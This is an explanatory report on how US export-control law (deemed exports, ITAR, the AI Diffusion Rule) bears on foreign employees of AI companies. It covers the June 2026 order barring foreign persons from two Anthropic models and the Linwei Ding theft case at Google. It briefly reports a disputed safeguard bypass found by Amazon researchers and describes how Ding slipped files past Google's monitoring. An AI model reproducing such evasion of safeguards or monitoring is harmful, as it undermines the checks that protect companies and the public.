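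Australia and Canada have placed their AI safety institutes in government departments, so hiring for them starts from the ordinary civil service rules. Australia's Public Service Act 1999 requires citizenship, but the head of an agency can waive it. Australian security clearances also normally require citizenship, and that requirement can be waived too. Canada has no general citizenship bar, but it gives preference to citizens and permanent residents in openly advertised competitions, so other foreigners have a chance mainly when no qualified person from those groups applies. Canadian security screening, like British vetting, depends heavily on whether officials can check enough of a person's past.

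## The US deemed-export rule and AI model weights

The deemed-export rule is the main legal limit on foreign staff at American AI companies, which do not have to follow the civil service rules that restrict hiring at the US and British government testing institutes. Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have worked with the rule for decades. It requires a licence only in certain cases, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely refuses one. The rule is harder to apply to AI because it is unclear whether it covers a model's weights, its answers or simply using the model.

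### What counts as an export inside the United States

The deemed-export rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers technology and source code but not object code. Source code is the text that programmers write, and object code is the version a computer runs. A company may therefore let a Chinese visa holder use a finished program even if it would need a licence to show them how the program works.

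According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023), "technology" includes the information needed to make, use, install, maintain, repair or refurbish an item. For most entries on the control list, the information must also be specific to whatever makes the item sensitive, so a general chemistry textbook would not qualify.

A release happens when a foreign person learns the technology through inspection, speech or writing. Boston College gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples, so a whiteboard conversation with a Chinese national in San Francisco can be an export to China. The test is what the person actually learns, so an engineer who has access to a folder of controlled code but never opens it has not received an export, although the company would need good records to prove that.

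The exclusions for published information and fundamental research exempt much AI work from the rule. A company that posts a model's weights for anyone to download has published them, so a Chinese citizen in Boston can study them without a licence. The research exclusion covers what scientists produce in open research but not confidential material they borrow for it. If a company lends a university laboratory an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement, the laboratory's paper may be exempt from export rules while the borrowed weights remain subject to them.

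When someone has ties to several countries, the export normally counts as going to the country of their latest citizenship or permanent residence. If their status is uncertain, for example because information connects them to a foreign missile programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country they are most strongly connected to.

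### From the control list to a licence

Suppose a safety team in San Francisco wants three new engineers to work on its unpublished source code. The first is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. The second is a Chinese citizen with a green card, and the third was born in China but is now a Canadian citizen.

The company first checks whether the code is on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS uses the label "EAR99" for items that are subject to its rules but not on the list, and a company can usually share these with staff from any country that is not under a US embargo. Most of an AI company's code is probably EAR99. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for an official classification, but these requests took 201 days on average in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the bureau's *Annual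 Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Companies can also classify their own items, and many will do so to avoid the wait.

BIS can require a licence for an unlisted item by sending a company an "is-informed letter". The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and thinks the same mechanism was the likely basis for the June order against Anthropic.

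Suppose the team's code is on the list and needs a licence for China but not for Canada, which is common because BIS requires few licences for Canada. The company then checks each engineer's immigration status. The green card holder is a US person, so the company can show her the code without a licence. But if she takes it on her laptop to visit her parents in Shanghai, she exports it to China and needs a licence, as an American-born colleague would.

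The visa holder and the Canadian are both foreign persons, so the company has to check whether it would need a licence to send the same code to their countries. Showing the code to the Canadian counts as an export to Canada, which needs no licence even though he grew up in China. Showing it to the visa holder counts as an export to China, and he doesn't qualify for a licence exception like those for nationals of partner countries.

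The company must therefore apply for a licence for him. According to Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The Defense, Energy and State departments may also review it. BIS can make approval conditional on safeguards in the company's technology control plan, the written procedure that governs who may access controlled technology.

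Until BIS decides, the company has to keep the visa holder away from the code. It can still employ him and give him other work, which is easy enough in a large company but much harder in a team of five whose whole project depends on the code.

A similar rule applies abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page, a foreign firm that has received controlled American technology needs a licence to share it with a non-permanent employee from a third country if exporting the technology to that country would require one. If an American company sent controlled technology to AISI in London, AISI might therefore need an American licence before showing it to a Chinese researcher on a short contract.

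### The stricter rules for military technology

ITAR, the State Department's rules on military technology, also exempts green card holders, but for other foreigners it counts every citizenship they have ever held. It also counts any country where they are now permanent residents, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations.

If the Canadian engineer was a Chinese citizen before he naturalised, showing him military technical data counts as an export to both Canada and China. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for China, so under ITAR he is in much the same position as the Chinese visa holder.

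| Engineer | Country of export under the EAR | Country of export under ITAR | Likely result under ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | China | China | Denial |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None | None | No licence needed |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen | Canada | Canada and China | Denial |

The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* describes the ITAR test differently, saying that the State Department office that runs ITAR looks at a person's country of birth. Birthplace and past citizenship usually give the same answer, but somebody born in Shanghai to French parents may never have been a Chinese citizen. In that case, China should not count under the wording of the regulation.

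ITAR matters for AI safety because a company cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will be civilian technology or military technical data. Just Security suggests that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from work meant to elicit weapons-related answers from a model, such as some chemical and nuclear evaluations, while still letting them use the model for other things. Based on the regulation's text, a careful company would treat the Canadian the same way.

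### The certification on the visa petition

Employers have to consider export law before many foreign engineers start work. An American employer files Form I-129 with the immigration service to sponsor someone for an H-1B visa, an L-1 visa (for staff transferring from an office abroad) or an O-1A visa (for people of extraordinary ability in science or business). For each of these visas, the employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and ITAR. It then ticks a box to state either that it needs no licence to release its technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will keep the worker away from the controlled material until it has it.

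Ticking the second box does not in itself block the visa, and the immigration service does not decide on the export licence. The certification mainly makes employers check early whether a licence is needed, because the form is signed under penalty of perjury.

The certification works less well for jobs that change. An AI company might hire a Chinese researcher to study whether chatbots flatter their users, correctly certify that no licence is necessary, and a year later ask the same researcher to help test a model's knowledge of pathogens. The company would have to repeat the export analysis, but the original form includes no reminder to do so. Some foreign staff are never the subject of a certification, though the deemed-export rule still applies to them. Many Canadians work under a trade-agreement status that they can request at the border, and recent graduates can often work for a time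 on their student visas.

### How often BIS refuses, and how long it takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled about 900 to 1,500 deemed-export applications a year from 2016 to 2022. In 2020 it reviewed 1,216, according to its *Statistical Analysis of U.S. Trade with the World 2020*. It approved 88%, denied six and returned the other 142 without a decision, which can happen when an application is incomplete or the applicant doesn't need a licence. Deemed exports made up 3% of all the licence applications it reviewed that year.

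The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied three of 482 deemed-export licences for Chinese nationals in 2020. Those 482 made up about 40% of the year's deemed-export cases, and the three denials were half of the year's total. Indian nationals accounted for under 9% of cases that year, according to BIS's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022*, although they hold several times as many H-1B visas as Chinese citizens do. The rule's paperwork therefore falls very unevenly on foreign engineers of different nationalities.

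The low refusal rate may understate how restrictive the rule is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies rarely apply for a licence unless they expect to get it. It was writing about exports to China, but the reasoning applies at least as well to employees. A manager who expects difficulty getting a licence can give a Chinese engineer another project or hire somebody else, and neither choice appears in the statistics. The figures are also from before the government became much stricter about licences for China in 2025.

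The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not usually publish separate processing times for deemed exports. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives the average for all licences as 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Chinese cases have generally taken longer. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Congress that they took about 77 days on average, against about 40 for all cases, according to the South China Morning Post.

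The law sets a limit of 90 days. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps. BIS has nine days for a first review, and other agencies then have 30 days to give their views. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee. The count pauses in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

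The 62-day average covers only the applications BIS has finished, so other applicants can be waiting much longer. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed its members and found applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most of the companies said comparable licences used to take one to three months. These companies have an interest in faster licensing, and most of their applications are probably for goods, so the survey provides little direct evidence about waits for engineers. But BIS's figures also show that it processed nearly 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. BIS attributes part of the delay to a 43-day government shutdown.

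A company may test a new model for only a few weeks before releasing it, so a Chinese tester's licence could easily arrive after the test is over, even if it takes only two months. The licence might still cover the next model if the application described the technology broadly enough.

BIS can also suspend a licence after granting it, so an employer that has followed the rules can still suddenly lose an engineer's work. In May 2025 BIS suspended a range of licences connected with China, including some for deemed exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). A trade consultant whose clients had received suspension letters said that employees might have to move to other projects, and added, "I imagine for some, it would mean firing the person." The consultant was anonymous, and other trade lawyers said that their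 clients had not received such letters, so it is hard to know how many people lost access.

### Why the 2022 chip controls left out foreign staff

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology to China. BIS would normally deny licences for the main items. Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, American companies would have needed licences before showing the technology to their Chinese employees, but BIS exempted deemed exports from the new requirement. A Chinese citizen at an American chip company could therefore keep working on technology that the company could not send to China.

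BIS made this choice deliberately, after consulting the National Security Council and the Defense, Energy and State departments. Its officials told the inspector general that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would illegally pass the technology on. They also argued that companies already have strong reasons to protect their secrets.

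The inspector general criticised BIS for relying on companies to track what foreign staff could see and never checking whether the companies' systems worked, but did not challenge the exemption. The GAO had raised similar concerns in 2002 and 2011 about whether employers followed the security conditions in their deemed-export licences.

BIS then asked for public comments on the exemption. Most commenters supported it and warned that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, take experienced employees off their work and disrupt planning. BIS kept the exemption and at first declined to write a plan for reducing the risk. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) repeated the criticism, and BIS agreed to do more outreach to companies.

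The inspector general gave no example of a Chinese employee who had leaked technology because of the exemption, but BIS had no programme that would have found one. The episode is important for AI because four departments and the White House considered a rule that would have affected many Chinese engineers in a strategic industry and decided it would do more harm than good.

In September 2024 BIS applied deemed-export controls to some newer chip technology but let companies keep sharing it with foreign staff they already employed. Two Chinese engineers in the same office could therefore face different rules if one was hired before the controls and the other after.

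### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. Most of the rule concerned exports of AI chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which at the time meant only the very largest. It did not cover weights that a developer had published.

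BIS listed model weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign employee can be a deemed export and need a licence, unless BIS makes an exemption, as it did for the chip controls. Releasing object code to foreign staff is not a deemed export, and weights look in some ways more like object code, since a computer runs them and no human can read them and understand how the model works. The classification had no practical effect under the Diffusion Rule, because BIS did not enforce the rule.

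In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. This was nearly four months after President Trump returned to office, although Rozenshtein writes that he rescinded it immediately. BIS's list of regulatory changes for that fiscal year includes only a press release about the rescission, and its annual report refers to a "rescission plan". A press release does not remove a regulation, so AI companies at first relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule.

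### Weights, answers and remote use

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous answers and controlling all use of it. Each kind of control would affect different people.

Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would affect the company's own foreign staff but not ordinary customers, since the weights stay on the company's servers while customers use the model. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

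A licence requirement for weights would probably not affect all foreign staff equally. Someone who tests a model by sending it questions does not need to see the weights. Security engineers who guard the files may need to, and so may interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. The requirement could therefore harm some kinds of safety research more than the rest of the company.

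A model's answers can arguably count as controlled technology, because the definition of technology depends on what the information is for and makes no exception for machine-generated information. If a foreign employee asks an internal model how to make a controlled item and gets a correct, detailed and unpublished method, the company has arguably released controlled technology to that employee. Rozenshtein, like Just Security, thinks the definition arguably covers such answers.

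There are several reasons for doubt. Models learn largely from public text, and the rules don't cover answers that only repeat published information. A wrong answer presumably isn't necessary for making anything. It is also unclear who has released what to whom. If a Chinese chemist in Boston works out a method alone with pen and paper, nobody has released it to her. A company could argue that the model is just a better tool for the same work, though that argument gets weaker as models do more of the work.

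Companies have to decide before anyone has settled these points. Criminal violations of the EAR can bring fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The penalties BIS imposed rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Its biggest recent cases concerned shipments of chip-making equipment and design software, not what employees saw at work. A cautious lawyer might still advise a company to keep its Chinese staff away from the most dangerous tests, even if the legal argument for doing so is uncertain.

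It is even less clear that using a model remotely is an export. Rozenshtein points out that American export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet, because the customer receives the results and the program stays where it is. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. It was still a bill in mid-June, when Rozenshtein was writing, and he takes it as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

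The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, but a foreign employee in San Francisco who types questions into a running model sees neither its weights nor its code. To bar that employee from the model altogether, the government would have to base the restriction on what the model's answers might contain. BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter, but only on something that counts as an export. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that the company's safeguards cannot reliably stop the model from giving dangerous answers.

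## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered the company's foreign staff as well as its customers and lasted 18 days. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

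### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 was for organisations that Anthropic had invited to use it for cyber defence through Project Glasswing.

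Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then warned the government that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An administration official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, a condition Anthropic could not have met by fixing the model.

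According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the bypass exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Officials had given the company only spoken evidence. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that nobody had warned it of a national security threat beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

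Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and told the Wall Street Journal that it did not describe a real bypass, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Her assessment supports Anthropic's position on how serious the fault was, but it doesn't settle whether the company refused to act.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. He required the company to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Fortune's source said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality,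 so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### The negotiations and the end of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Wingrove and Metz report that Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role to reduce friction.

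Amazon's warning is enough to explain the order's timing, though some observers suspected that the order was part of a dispute already under way between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which gives the suspicion some support.

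Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. In a second letter he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not apply to Fable 5.

For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was designed for the public. This makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about how many people could use each model. They had a list of the organisations that would get Mythos 5, whereas almost anybody could sign up for Fable 5. That worry doesn't explain why Anthropic's own staff still needed a licence for Fable 5. The negotiators may have dealt with one model at a time.

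Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, explicitly included deemed exports. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the company had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick had already written in his 26 June letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". None of these commitments concerns whom Anthropic may employ.

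Axios saw the 26 June letter but reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed in the models to satisfy the government (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

### Which employees needed a licence

Anthropic said publicly that the order applied to "any foreign national", including its own employees. Many people took this to mean anyone without an American passport. Lutnick had written "foreign person", which excludes green card holders. The export rules treat the two terms as equivalent, so Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers had to know those rules to understand it correctly.

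The misunderstanding led to false rumours that Andrej Karpathy could not use his own employer's models because he was not American. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic in May to lead a team working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He holds a green card, so he was a US person and the order did not apply to him. IBTimes UK explained this in its article, but the headline said he was locked out.

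*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, also gets the definition of foreign persons slightly wrong. It describes them as people who are not "lawful residents or citizens", which would exempt an engineer on an H-1B visa.

Anthropic's statement also omitted that Lutnick's letter covered any destination abroad, whoever received the model there. Read literally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence for an American employee working in Britain, and the 26 June exemption mentioned only "foreign national employees". The wording could therefore be read to allow access for a British engineer but not for an American colleague in the same office, though nobody can have intended that.

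The table shows which models Anthropic needed a licence for, going by the wording of the letters and assuming that AISI, as a British body, was not on the list of approved US institutions.

| Person | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer in the US on a work visa | Both | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| Anthropic engineer in the US with a green card | Neither | Neither | Neither |
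| Foreign employee of an approved US institution | Both | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| AISI tester in London | Both | Both | Neither |

### The effect on safety work

Anthropic has not published how many employees lost access. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. This claim is based on the share of technical staff born abroad, which includes naturalised citizens and green card holders like Karpathy, so the share locked out must be lower, possibly by a lot.

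Foreign persons were much easier to identify among staff than among customers. American employers must check that each hire may legally work, and they sponsor many of the visas themselves, so Anthropic would have known which employees were foreign persons. Just Security reports that the company kept these employees from using the two models. The order did not stop US persons inside the United States from working on the models, but Anthropic's statement does not say whether they did.

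Safety work at Anthropic probably didn't stop altogether, and no good evidence suggests that it did. A foreign researcher could still study the company's other models, including Opus 4.8. The order restricted work on the two newest models. For example, a visa holder who wanted to check whether a repaired safeguard in Fable 5 worked would have needed a licence just to send the model a question.

Rozenshtein warned that a control on the models' weights could keep out some of the people needed to fix the fault. Licensing would have been too slow to help. Licence applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, so Anthropic would have received an answer to one filed on 12 June about six weeks after the controls ended.

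On the other hand, Anthropic satisfied the government in 18 days, while its foreign staff lacked access to Mythos 5 for 14 of those days and to Fable 5 for all 18. Perhaps it had enough US persons to do the repair, or the government wanted promises more than technical changes. Either way, the episode is weak evidence that foreign researchers were indispensable to this fix. A ban that lasted six months or covered every new model would better test how much Anthropic needs them, since foreign staff would miss whole rounds of safety testing.

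Confusion caused some of the disruption. Nearly a week after the order, many employees still didn't know why the government had issued it, according to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV. Managers' explanations had changed several times. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. The quoted messages are about customers, the government's reasons and the company's survival, and none describes a safety project that had to stop.

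### Outside testers

AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, along with the US government and several private organisations. Under the order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give either model to any AISI tester, even an American, because the legal definition of a foreign person includes organisations and London was a foreign destination. AISI presumably lost access to both models when Anthropic switched them off for all users, but Anthropic did not mention testers separately in its statement.

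Some of the selected organisations that had been using an older Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, since April kept their access throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It names two, Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing but learned after the order that it would not get access. AISI had tested Mythos Preview earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether it still had access in June.

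The Next Web's conclusion that the pattern followed the export rule is only partly convincing. In the passage that Harvard Law Review quotes, Lutnick named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, not the preview. If the order didn't cover the preview, Anthropic had no legal duty to refuse ENISA, and if it did, Cisco would presumably have had to keep the model from its own foreign engineers. In practice, an organisation's home country seems to have mattered more than the nationality of the model's users.

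The US testing center, then called CAISI, employs only citizens, so the order did not cover its staff. They could legally have kept testing the models, but their British counterparts, who had run joint tests with them, could not.

According to Semafor, officials also objected that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners they considered too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A company with such links might employ no Chinese citizens.

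### The legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, confirming Rozenshtein's expectation that it was an is-informed letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, from the EAR, lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

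An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Is-informed letters are routine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that those sent to chip companies concern particular buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes. The letter to Anthropic covered everyone in the world who was not a US person.

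Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that officials had reason to fear that foreign intelligence services would misuse the models. They object that the rule applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick used it against every country. It is hard to see how a risk from Chinese military intelligence justifies barring a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from the models.

The government could defend a worldwide requirement as the only sure way to stop people in friendly countries from passing things on. Export officials do worry about this kind of diversion, and chips have reached China through third countries. But the argument would apply equally to US citizens, whom the order did not restrict. Lutnick also did not explain which military uses he had in mind.

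Lawyers also objected that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. BIS told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on BIS's website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not release technology, because a release has to reveal something.

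A Harvard Law Review essay considers the government's possible reply that access to a model might eventually give away the model itself. Someone can ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay rejects the argument by comparing models with ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule exempts a program's object code, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it.

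The comparison is reasonable, but distillation may be a bigger practical risk because rivals have a strong commercial reason to do it and can automate the questions.

These objections are much weaker for staff who work directly with the weights. The essay makes an exception for them because showing someone the weights probably does release technology. The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for foreign staff such as interpretability researchers and the engineers who protect the files, and weakest for a customer in Toronto. An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend in court and would still have excluded some safety researchers.

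Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court. Legion, a US company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

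In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked the Commerce Department to confirm the order's legal basis and explain how other developers could tell whether their models might face the same treatment (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The earlier proposal to bar foreign staff

The order alarmed other AI companies partly because officials had already discussed barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models. Industry opposition kept that idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 2 June. Just Security attributes this account to The Information, a technology news site, which covered the industry's fears in *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*.

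Just Security's summary does not name the officials or say how far the idea got, so it may never have been more than a suggestion. But a general ban would have been far more serious than the June letter, because it would have stopped every American company from giving foreign nationals normal access. A visa holder barred from Anthropic's newest models could still look for a job at another American company. The administration was also inconsistent. In a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter, it had promised to help companies vet their staff.

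Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a Slack message that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to officials that nobody can keep a lead in AI without recruiting worldwide. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays this from The Information. Kwon also said that much was still unknown and that OpenAI was trying to work out what the order meant for everyone else.

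An undated post reproduced on Backlist was more pessimistic. It warned that OpenAI researchers on visas would "probably lose access" to internal models within a couple of months and so be unable to do their jobs. This was one person's prediction, and the post gives no sign that the government or OpenAI had decided to cut off access.

By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions on Anthropic. The number of signatories later passed 150.

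Mayer Brown's lawyers warned clients that the order could be read broadly, in which case any company whose foreign employees build or maintain AI systems might need licences, whether those employees work in the United States or abroad. They said it could also be read narrowly, as an attempt only to stop these two models from helping hackers. The government has since lifted the controls, which fits the narrow reading better, but it never withdrew its claim that access to a model can be an export.

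### After the controls ended

In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time. Just Security's lawyers point out that the settlement applied only to two models, so a future model from any company could face the same treatment.

The government approved organisations one by one for the next major release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials choosing which companies could use the latest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

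This approach probably restricts foreign staff less than the June order did. The exemption for Mythos 5 covered approved institutions and their foreign employees, so a Chinese engineer at an approved bank could use the model if the bank let her. Testers at small nonprofits or foreign institutes may do worse, because access depends on whether their employer is approved.

Companies had little guidance about future models. Axios reported that the 2 June executive order set up voluntary cooperation but no licensing system. Lutnick's letters applied only to Anthropic. Just Security urges the government to publish a clear framework, so that companies no longer have to infer from those letters when foreign staff need a licence. Without a framework, an AI company that hires a visa holder to test its next model cannot be sure that person will be allowed to use it.

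## Theft cases at AI companies and how the companies screen staff

The June order against Anthropic came amid growing concern in Washington about theft by AI companies' staff, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal. Days earlier, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had asked officials how to keep China and other adversaries from stealing model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

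### What Ding took and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its data centres run AI efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential material about the company's chips and the systems that coordinate thousands of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying that material on 21 May 2022. He pasted text from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's software monitored certain transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection, and he continued for nearly a year.

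Prosecutors' estimate of what the former Google engineer took grew from more than 500 files in 2024 to 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They covered Google's custom AI chips, its other chip systems, a network card and the software that runs them all together, but did not include model weights.

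Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding then spent five months in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. In one document, Zhisuan cited its team's experience with Google's platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

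Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. Over the next two and a half weeks he downloaded those files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

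On 29 December Google learned, through a tip according to The Wire China, that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. Google locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its cameras had also filmed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. FBI agents carried out their first search on 6 January, the day before Ding's flight.

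Google's logs had recorded the main theft, but nobody looked at that part of them for 19 months. Google would have found it three weeks sooner if it had done a fuller search on 8 December. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the employee seems to have formed the plan about three years after he joined.

### From espionage charges to a one-year sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15. To prove espionage, prosecutors must also show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign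 government or a body it controls.

The prosecutors' main evidence on that point was Ding's application in late 2023 to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of many Chinese programmes that offer money and other benefits to people who bring expertise from abroad. He wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two state-controlled entities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. Ding's lawyers replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. They also argued that the documents were not really secret, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them.

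The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

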